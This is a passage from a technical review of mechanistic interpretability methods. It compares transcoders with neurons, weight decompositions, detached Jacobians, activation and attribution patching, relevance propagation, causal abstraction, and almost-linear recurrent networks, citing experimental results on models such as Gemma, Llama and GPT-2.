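Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared whole replacement models. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token. These neurons alone reproduced the layer's output poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error had a larger variance than the output. The researchers then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output. Because the correction is linear, it only gives each neuron a new output vector, and an analyst can fold it into the layer's weights.

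With this correction, the neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence, which measures how far a replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP layer's output less accurately. As with affine surrogates, a replacement can fail to reproduce much of the output's variance with little effect on the model's predictions. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior.

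But they trained the neurons' corrections partly to reduce KL divergence, and compared the corrected neurons with uncorrected transcoders. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training. A fairer test would give the transcoders a correction matrix trained in the same way.

### What transcoders add

The same study gives good evidence that transcoders find concepts that single neurons don't isolate. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of a model for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished the pair from near misses. They looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, and the figure for a transcoder trained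 with the plain TopK objective was 2.6%.

Word pairs may be an unusually favorable case for transcoder features, since each pair is rare and easy to define. Across 113 broader classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and programming languages, the best neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature in every model tested. A feature can also detect a concept without being one the original model uses, and the researchers are unsure whether the models represent word pairs separately.

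Transcoders look more useful in early layers, where neuron features are rarer. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most 33% of the nodes in the first third of the layers, and at least 40% in the last third for all but one transcoder. Even in later layers, transcoders can separate concepts that share neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. More generally, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations were harder to interpret.

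### Splitting the weights and keeping the activation function

A transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the MLP layer. Weight-decomposition methods avoid replacing the activation function. They split the matrices on either side of it into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

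where component $c$ reads the input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each component is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, every component is multiplied by some number between its importance and 1, and the model's output should stay nearly the same.

 The researchers choose some of these numbers at random and others to do as much damage as possible.

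This requires that the unimportant components be removable in any combination, not only all at once. Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table with one invented component per training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. It would fit the outputs perfectly without explaining how the model computes them.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 components, of which 205 were in use at an average position. With only the important components active, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant components are not fully removable. A search for the most damaging combination of them produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps.

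When each method used its usual training objective, the decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same objective, although the decomposition's results depended less on the choice of objective. The decomposition also avoided a fault of transcoders, which kept splitting their features into narrower ones as they were made wider. Allowing the decomposition eight times as many components left the number it used almost unchanged.

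Another method makes the connections themselves sparse. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ in which most entries are zero. They choose $A$ and $B$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2$$

over recorded inputs $h$, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ then reads from and writes to only some of the available entries. In models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, replacing one matrix this way matched the loss of a transcoder while using less than 1% as much data. The resulting circuits also needed fewer nonzero weights to preserve the model's behavior on a task.

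That comparison favors sparse weights in two ways. Transcoder features have dense encoder and decoder vectors, so each one adds many connections to the count. And in GPT-2 small, the comparison replaced the matrix after the activation function, which is linear, so a transcoder's main advantage, its ability to approximate a nonlinearity, doesn't apply. A harder test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and kept the original activation functions. The loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after the researchers fine-tuned the nonzero entries. A model of similar sparsity trained from scratch reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as many tokens.

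Neither method explains how components interact at the activation function, so dividing a neuron's output among its sources remains a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though a preliminary analysis suggests the interactions may be simpler than the worst case. Yan and colleagues measured these interactions in GPT-2 small. Apart from a small group, units after the activation function made nearly uncorrelated contributions, while units before it interacted much more widely.

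## Computing a linear map for one input and testing it

Transcoders and weight decompositions analyze a model one layer at a time. For a single prompt, an analyst can also represent the entire model as one linear map from the input embeddings to the final residual stream vector. Differentiating the model gives one such map, and freezing its nonlinear quantities gives another. Both maps can match the model on that prompt, but they give different predictions about the effect of a change.

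### Two linear maps at the same point

SiLU, the activation function in SwiGLU layers, is a simple case. It multiplies its input by a gate, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is always between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x).$$

At $x = 1$, the gate and the output are both 0.73. Freezing the gate turns the function into $0.73x$. The derivative at that point is larger, $\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x)) = 0.93$, because raising the input also increases the gate. The tangent line is $0.93x - 0.20$.

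| Input | True output | Frozen gate | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

The tangent is much more accurate for a small change. At an input of 1.1, its error is 0.001, while the frozen map's is 0.021. But the frozen map is exact at zero, where the tangent is wrong. The frozen map's slope is the average slope between zero and the current input, so the map better predicts what would happen if the input were removed.

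The same distinction applies to a whole model. Suppose an operation has the form $f(x) = A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ contains the gates, the attention weights or the normalization divisor. The derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij} + \sum_k \frac{\partial A_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\,x_k.$$

The ordinary Jacobian includes both terms, while the detached Jacobian keeps only $A_{ij}$. It is named after a programming command that makes automatic differentiation treat a value as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues use a Jacobian of this kind for the edges of attribution graphs, and they also block the paths through the MLP layers.

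Normalization makes the two Jacobians differ even more. RMSNorm turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0.85, 1.13)$ by dividing by 3.54. If that divisor is frozen, multiplying the map by the input gives the output. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives $(0, 0)$, because making the vector slightly longer doesn't change the normalized result. If an analyst used the ordinary Jacobian to divide the output among parts of the input, the contributions would therefore sum to zero instead of to the output.

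### One matrix for each token

To compute a detached Jacobian for a language model, an analyst runs the model on a prompt, freezes every gate, attention pattern and divisor at its value on that run, and differentiates the final vector $y$ with respect to the embedding $x_j$ of each token. In a model without bias terms, this gives

$$y = \sum_j D_j\,x_j,$$

with one matrix $D_j$ for each token. For models in the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum matches the true final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double-precision arithmetic. The remaining difference is rounding error.

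In the singular value decomposition of each matrix, the singular values measure the strength of each pair of read and written directions. In these models, a few strong pairs account for most of a matrix's effect. A measure called the stable rank expresses this as a single number:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i S_i^2}{S_{\max}^2},$$

where the $S_i$ are the singular values. Values of 10, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.05, so a matrix with these values behaves almost as if it had one direction. The stable rank of the map from the embeddings to a given layer falls steadily with depth.

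The unembedding can turn the written directions into lists of tokens. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.1 8B continues with "Golden". The strongest directions in its early layers give unintelligible lists. Later layers give general words for bridges, then place names around San Francisco, and finally "Golden". Qwen 3 8B continues the same text with "only", and its lists contain words such as "highway" and "exit" before "only" appears.

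"Golden" unsurprisingly appears at the end, since the matrices have to produce the vector that predicts it. The progression through the earlier layers is more interesting, but an analyst could look for it with less computation by applying the unembedding to the residual stream itself. The detached Jacobian adds a breakdown by input token and the directions in each token that the model uses.

These matrices can also steer a model. One test took the detached Jacobian of a middle layer, computed on a text about the Golden Gate, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated text, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon. These pilot results cover only a handful of prompts and are weak evidence about the map as a whole. A matrix whose output lies mostly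 in one direction will push the model toward the same concept whatever embeddings it is applied to, so the test doesn't show that the matrix describes how the model uses its input.

### Why an exact match proves little

Many linear maps can reproduce the output for a single input. For example, the maps $(1, 2)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(-1, 3)$ all give 5 for the input $(1, 2)$, but they give 6, 10 and 4 for the input $(2, 2)$. Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so a matrix that maps one residual stream vector to another has about 16.8 million entries, and matching one output gives only 4,096 linear equations for them.

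The detached Jacobian comes from the model's own weights, so it is not an arbitrary choice from all these matrices. But there is still some choice in what to freeze. For example, suppose a gated MLP layer multiplies two signals, $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, to give an output of 6.

| Rule | Credit to $u$ | Credit to $v$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $u$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze $v$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half to each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
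| Derivative times value | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The first three rules all reproduce the output. But if $u$ drops to 1, the true output is 3, while the rule that freezes $u$ predicts 6, the rule that freezes $v$ predicts 3, and the half rule predicts 4.5. If $v$ drops instead, the rule that freezes $u$ is right and the one that freezes $v$ is wrong. We can only find out which description is useful by changing something in the model and seeing what happens.

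### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is the standard way to do this. The analyst writes two prompts that differ in one respect. In the receiver-naming task, for example, Bob hands over the drink in the clean prompt and Alice does in the corrupted one. The analyst then runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the logit of "Alice" rises relative to that of "Bob", the component carries information about who should receive the drink.

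Moving a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while moving a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Each input to an OR gate will look important in the first test, but neither will in the second.

Each swap requires another run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching avoids these runs by treating the model as linear around the corrupted prompt. If $a$ is a component's activation and $M$ is the difference between the two logits, it estimates the effect of a swap as

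$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for testing each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt. Because the estimates are linear, they can be added. For instance, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores.

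Nanda compared the two methods on the receiver-naming task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and patterns, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda suggests that this MLP layer works as an extension of the embedding, which has a separate entry for each token, so there is little reason to expect values between two tokens to behave smoothly.

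### Where the linear estimate fails

Nanda thinks attribution patching fails on the residual stream largely because of normalization. Suppose the final stream is $(4, 0)$ on the corrupted prompt and $(0, 4)$ on the clean one, and the score is the second normalized entry minus the first. Replacing the corrupted stream with the clean one raises the score from −1.41 to 1.41, an increase of 2.83. Attribution patching predicts only half that increase. At $(4, 0)$, a small change in the first entry changes only the vector's length, which normalization removes. The score's derivative with respect to that entry is therefore zero, so the prediction omits the effect of reducing it from 4 to 0.

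Freezing the divisor gives an estimate of 2.83, which is correct because the two streams have the same length. If the clean stream were $(0, 8)$, the true increase would still be 2.83, but the estimate would be 4.24. Nanda considers freezing the divisor reasonable if the model doesn't use normalization for a meaningful computation. This condition rules out freezing it in studies of GPT-2's confidence neurons.

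When attention is saturated, a linear estimate can miss an important component. If a head chooses between two positions with scores $s$ and 0, the first position's weight is $\sigma(s)$. Suppose that $s$ is 6 on the corrupted prompt and that patching in the clean query lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.02. Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. To fix this, they recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This gives the full change of −0.88 in the example, and doing it for all queries and keys takes less extra compute than two forward runs.

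A second kind of false negative comes from effects that nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. An 11% error in estimating the indirect effect could reduce the estimated total to almost zero. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 gives an estimate close to 10. The average keeps the component on the list of candidates for activation patching, although it doesn't measure the effect accurately.

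They examined three neurons whose rankings improved most with this method. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes.

Components that attribution patching wrongly ranks highly are less of a problem, since activation patching can rule them out. To check for components that attribution patching still misses, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components together. If these groups have little effect, they can calculate a bound that any overlooked effect is unlikely to exceed.

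### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation offers a different solution. It starts with a score at the output and passes credit back through the network, with a separate rule for each kind of operation. For an activation $a_i$, the credit is

$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i,$$

where the coefficient $\rho_i$ plays the role of a gradient. The rules aim to keep the total credit the same from layer to layer. Many of them amount to freezing:

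| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | freeze the divisor |
| SiLU or GeLU, written as input times gate | freeze the gate |
| Attention | freeze the pattern |
| Product of two signals | give half the credit to each |
| Linear map | use the ordinary gradient |

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines these rules with attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by $\rho$ instead of by the gradient, which requires the same amount of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a substitute model that has the same forward pass but a modified backward pass. The substitute's outputs are therefore identical to the original model's, so the rules can be judged only by how well they predict the results of real swaps.

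Jafari and colleagues tested this in eight models, using 100 prompt pairs for the receiver-naming task. The table shows how strongly attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) correlated with activation patching in four of those models.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
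| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. The SiLU example suggests one reason for the gains. Patching often changes an activation by a large amount, and the average slope from freezing can then approximate the effect better than the slope at one point.

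The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker. Its gated layers are probably not the cause, because RelP reached 0.98 on the MLP outputs of Qwen2-0.5B, which also has them. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would get a perfect score. Relevance propagation has a rule that freezes attention patterns, but Jafari and colleagues didn't use it in these experiments. They used the ordinary gradient through the softmax, which can still miss the effect of a saturated head.

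A second experiment used RelP to choose sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The resulting circuits preserved about as much of the model's behavior as circuits found with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. RelP needed only one backward pass, compared with ten steps for integrated gradients.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

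Rather than change the gradient rules, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and estimate its error. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second corrects for the way the slope itself changes. It needs only the product $H\delta$, which one more backward pass can compute without ever constructing the full matrix.

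Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is not enough to correct the error. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change in the neuron. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

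Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute attribution patching scores for all components.
2. Divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. If this ratio, called the reliability score, is near or above 1, treat the estimate as suspect.
3. Correct only the suspect estimates. For large changes, divide the patch into several smaller steps and recompute the first and second derivatives at each one.

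The saturated attention head shows why smaller steps can be necessary. The original estimate was −0.02 and the second-order term is −0.08, so the reliability score is about 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. But adding the second-order term gives only −0.10, while the true change is −0.88, because the curvature is also small where the softmax is saturated. Taking four steps of −2 gives a total estimate of −0.95.

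On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. On a harder setting in a smaller model, the method was more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation. The theoretical limit on the remaining error assumes that the curvature doesn't change too abruptly along the patch. Zhang and Wang estimated this limit from a few points along the path. The estimated limit held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so it is useful but not guaranteed to hold.

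### Testing an attribution graph

Attribution patching predicts effects in the original model, so activation patching can check those predictions directly. An attribution graph instead describes the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a feature has the effects in the original model that the graph predicts.

One experiment turned off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72. A feature's total influence on the output, including indirect routes, also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

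Part of this agreement comes from the design of the test. During the intervention, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns at their original values. They also fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers to avoid double-counting the effect of a feature that writes to several layers. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a fixed linear sum, which the experiment is almost certain to confirm. If a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C, then suppressing A will almost automatically suppress B, so the informative result is whether C also changes.

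A broader test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the normalized squared error must be at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, even with the best possible scaling, so most of the error at that layer is in the direction of the change rather than its size.

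The agreement gets much worse in later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause the errors in size, because the original model would rescale the perturbed stream and the replacement model does not.

Their case studies were more successful than these figures might suggest. In one, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph had separate groups of features for the words and for the letters they supply. Reversing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for an acronym beginning "DA", as expected from the graph. But in such experiments the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked only whether the effect went in the expected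 direction. They also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the output. These choices make it easier to confirm that a mechanism exists than to show how much of the behavior it explains.

### When other components compensate

A test with fixed attention patterns also misses any changes in attention that an intervention would normally cause. GPT-2 small contains backup heads, which take over when a head that copies out the receiver's name stops working. Nanda reports that deleting head 9 in layer 9 significantly increases the direct contributions of two kinds of later head, apparently because those heads change where they attend.

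Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right name, and deleting it makes a backup head add 2 more. The logit then falls by 1, whereas a test with frozen patterns would show a fall of 3. As with frozen and recomputed divisors, the two figures measure different things. The Aunt Sally experiments of Kamath and colleagues suggest that this kind of compensation also occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

If a head has a perfect backup, activation patching might show almost no effect, while attribution patching, a linear estimate that ignores the full nonlinear response, would still give the head a high score. Nanda argues that this sometimes makes the linear estimate more useful than the exact measurement when searching for candidate components. GPT-2's backup heads may exist because its training randomly disabled some attention connections, but Nanda notes that newer models, which mostly aren't trained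 this way, also seem to have some redundancy.

Running the intervention both with and without frozen patterns separates these possibilities. A large effect with frozen patterns and a small one without them points to compensation. If neither test shows an effect, the component probably doesn't matter for the difference between the two prompts, though it may do something that both prompts require.

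### When the explanation is allowed to be nonlinear

The tests so far ask whether a component or feature has the predicted effect. Causal abstraction asks a more ambitious question, whether a whole model carries out a proposed algorithm. For the receiver-naming task, an algorithm might first determine whether the names appear in the order Alice, Bob, Alice or Alice, Bob, Bob, and then choose the name that appears only once. To test this, an analyst does the following:

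1. Choose an invertible function, the alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the order of the names.
2. Run the model on two prompts. Replace the assigned coordinates in the first run with their values from the second.
3. Convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the model finish.
4. Check whether its answer is the one the algorithm would give with the same variable swapped.

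The share of correct answers is the interchange intervention accuracy. Training adjusts the alignment map to maximize this accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations, so the test is a search for a set of directions that stores the variable.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the two match perfectly. The main assumptions are that every input produces different activations in each layer, that for any given output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it, and that the network already solves the task.

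The result holds because of the first two assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can determine the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in the assigned coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can select activations that make the model produce the required answer. The alignment map then implements the algorithm, and the model only has to supply the input and produce the output.

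The problem also appears in practice, even in models that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the alignment map for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and reached 100% accuracy on the receiver-naming algorithm when the models' weights were still random. The largest model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect throughout training. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, the relevant variables appeared harder to access in the last layer with linear maps, but nonlinear maps removed this difference.

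Sutter and colleagues give several reasons why the result doesn't make causal abstraction useless. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that training will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs. When the test prompts contained names that were absent from the training prompts, the nonlinear map had low accuracy, as expected if it had learned an answer for each combination of names. Accuracy also stayed near 50% for one of the algorithms for the small network, which requires the network to keep a copy of its first input, apparently because the alignment map wasn't large enough.

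Linear maps were also more informative. Their accuracy roughly followed the Pythia model's own performance during training and approached 100% only at the end, which is what an analyst would hope to see if the map finds something the model has learned. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have done part of the task. The researchers think the pattern suggests linear representations but say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.

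Researchers had a similar debate earlier about probes, because a powerful classifier can find information that the model never uses. They developed several partial remedies, including testing how much a probe can memorize and penalizing complexity. For causal abstraction, two checks follow fairly directly from these experiments. An analyst can fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, and can test the map on names or other content not used to fit it. If the random copy does as well as the trained model, or the accuracy disappears on new content, the result provides little evidence about what the model learned.

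Restricting the map to linear functions is a stronger safeguard, but it could lead an analyst to reject a correct account of the recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. Those networks store each token at its own order of magnitude. Allowing a nonlinear map would avoid that mistake only if the analyst had an independent reason to choose its form, such as a specific hypothesis about how the network scales each token.

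## Separating memory from switching in recurrent and state-space models

A transformer passes each token's vector through its activation functions once per layer, however long the text is. A recurrent network applies the same activation function at every step and feeds the result into the next one, so the number of cases to analyze grows with the length of the sequence. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 on-off combinations at a single step, but over 100 steps they have up to $2^{1000}$ series of combinations, each with its own affine map from the inputs to the final state. An error in approximating one step also carries over into later steps.

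However, much of a recurrent network's work is storing information for later steps, which a linear recurrence can do. Researchers have therefore tried to find out which computations need a nonlinearity inside the recurrence and how few nonlinear units are enough.

### Memory in a linear recurrence

Unrolling the linear recurrence $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ from a starting state of zero gives

$$h_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} A^j B\,x_{t-j}.$$

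This is the recurrent counterpart of path expansion. The sum has one exact term for each past input, and its matrices are the same for every sequence.

The eigenvalues of $A$ show how long an input lasts. For almost every matrix, there are coordinates, possibly complex, in which $A$ is diagonal. Each step then multiplies each coordinate by its own eigenvalue $\lambda$, so an input from $j$ steps ago is scaled by $\lambda^j$ in that coordinate.

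| Eigenvalue | Factor after 10 steps | Factor after 100 steps | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 | fast decay |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | slow decay |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | running sum |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.70 | growth |
| Complex, size 1, angle 36° | 1 | 1 | oscillation with a period of 10 steps |

A coordinate with an eigenvalue just below 1 adds up its inputs while slowly forgetting them. Researchers call this a slow mode, and it is the basic form of memory in these networks.

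In a linear recurrence, the effect of a new input doesn't depend on the current state, whatever the eigenvalues are. A linear recurrence also can't store a bit by settling into one of two separate stable states, because without input it has at most one isolated fixed point (a state that the update leaves unchanged). An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves any stored value, but also any noise added to it.

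The addition problem, an established test of selective memory, shows the limitation. At each step, the network receives a number $s_t$ and a mark $m_t$, which is 1 at two random steps and 0 at all others. At the end, it must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Brenner and Koppe prove that no linear recurrence can do this. Its output has the form

$$y = \sum_t (\alpha_t s_t + \beta_t m_t) + \gamma,$$

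where the coefficients depend on the step but not on the input. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ would have to be 1 when step $t$ has a mark and 0 when it doesn't, and the marks move from one sequence to the next.

A single ReLU removes the obstacle by selecting which numbers enter memory. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(s_t + m_t - 1)$ equals $s_t$ at a marked step and 0 at any other. A linear unit with an eigenvalue of 1 can then provide the memory by adding up these outputs. For the numbers 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, with the first and last marked, the ReLU outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the linear unit ends at 0.8.

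### Almost-linear recurrent networks

Brenner and Koppe use a network in which the experimenter chooses how many units are nonlinear. The almost-linear RNN has $M$ units and computes

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + h.$$

The function $\Phi$ applies a ReLU to the last $P$ units and leaves the other $M-P$ unchanged. The matrix $W$ mixes the units, $C$ brings in the input $s_t$, and $h$ is a constant. The matrix $A$ is diagonal, with nonzero entries only for the ReLU units, so each of these can also pass on its own value from before the ReLU. A linear readout turns the state into an answer, which keeps the nonlinear computation in the recurrence, where the experimenters want to study it.

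At every step, an analyst can write down a bitcode with a 1 for each ReLU unit that is positive and a 0 for each of the others. If a network has two ReLU units with values of 0.7 and −0.2, its bitcode is 10. There are $2^P$ possible bitcodes, and each identifies a region of the state space with a single affine update:

$$z_t = (A + W D_b)\,z_{t-1} + C s_t + h.$$

Here $D_b$ is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each ReLU that is off and a 1 for every other unit. Inside a region, the eigenvalues of $A + W D_b$ describe the memory just as they do for a linear recurrence. Without input, the region has at most one fixed point, $(I - A - W D_b)^{-1}h$, which exists only if that point lies inside the region. The sequence of bitcodes shows when the network switched from one linear system to another. By training networks with different values of $P$, Brenner and Koppe could see how much switching a task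 requires and then examine what happens when the bitcode changes.

### What each task required

Classifying film reviews as positive or negative required no switching. Networks with 100 ReLUs were not significantly more accurate than networks with none. One eigenvalue was close to 1 and the rest were much smaller, so the state moved almost entirely along one line, which accounted for 98% of its variance. The state made its large movements at words such as "worst" and "terrible". The network was essentially adding up word scores, which can't handle negations such as "not good" but seems to be enough for most whole reviews. An MLP processed the word vectors before they reached the recurrence, so this result concerns only nonlinearity across time.

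Other tasks showed clear differences. These figures are averages over training runs:

| Task | No ReLUs | Some ReLUs | Only ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, symbols correct | 58% | 92% (3 of 50 units) | 39% |
| Addition, mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.0003 (3 of 50) | 0.0007 |
| Context-dependent choice, accuracy | about 50% | about 95% (3 of 50) | about 95% |
| SCAN, sequences correct | 20–30% | over 99.9% (32 of 128) | about 96% |

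In the copying task, a network receives eight symbols, each one of four kinds, and must reproduce them after a 200-step delay. A single ReLU was often enough for perfect recall. In one such network, the ReLU divided the state space into two regions. The network took in and reproduced the symbols in one region, and during the delay its state followed a long path through the other. Where the state entered this path depended on the symbols, so its position when the recall signal came identified them.

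This solution relies on a fixed delay. When the delay varied, networks needed a different strategy and passed through several regions during recall. In those networks, the bitcodes alone identified the current symbol about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

On the addition problem, the linear network's error of 0.15 is close to the 0.167 that results from always answering 1, if the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Trained networks with two ReLUs divided the computation much as the hand-built example does. The state drifted slowly within one region and crossed into another only at the two marked steps, where it jumped by the amount needed to end at the right total.

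Context-dependent choice requires a network to add up a series of inputs and report either the sign of the total or the opposite sign, depending on a cue at the start. A network with one linear unit and one ReLU unit reached 96% accuracy. The ReLU stayed on in one context and mostly off in the other, which reversed the direction in which the linear unit accumulated evidence.

The results are less clear for a version based on recordings from a rat. Under one rule the rat had to respond to sounds from the left, and under the other to sounds with a low pitch. Brenner and Koppe report in their main text that linear networks performed at chance, but in their appendix they report that linear networks with three units often solved the task perfectly, and that linear networks reached about 87% when they also had to reproduce the rat's neural activity.

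A linear network should not be able to solve trials with the same timing perfectly, because it adds one number for the side, one for the pitch and one for the rule. A high sound on the left calls for a response only under the side rule, so that rule would have to add more than the pitch rule. A low sound on the right requires the reverse. The 87% figure is easier to explain, because those networks responded to every sound that was on the left or low, which is wrong only when the two rules disagree.

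### When fully nonlinear networks win

Brenner and Koppe also trained single networks on eleven short tasks at once, such as responding toward a remembered direction, responding away from it, or judging whether two stimuli match. Linear networks solved two of the eleven tasks. Adding one ReLU improved performance on nearly all of them, because its boundary could separate "toward" from "away" responses in several tasks.

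The best number of ReLUs depended on the amount of data. With 20 training examples per task, networks with 1 to 8 ReLUs did best. With 50 examples, the best networks had 4 to 16. With 500, networks made entirely of ReLUs did best, though those with 2 to 8 were still competitive. The bitcodes suggest that when there are few ReLUs, related tasks have to share regions, so examples of one task help with another. With 64 ReLUs, almost every task had its own regions.

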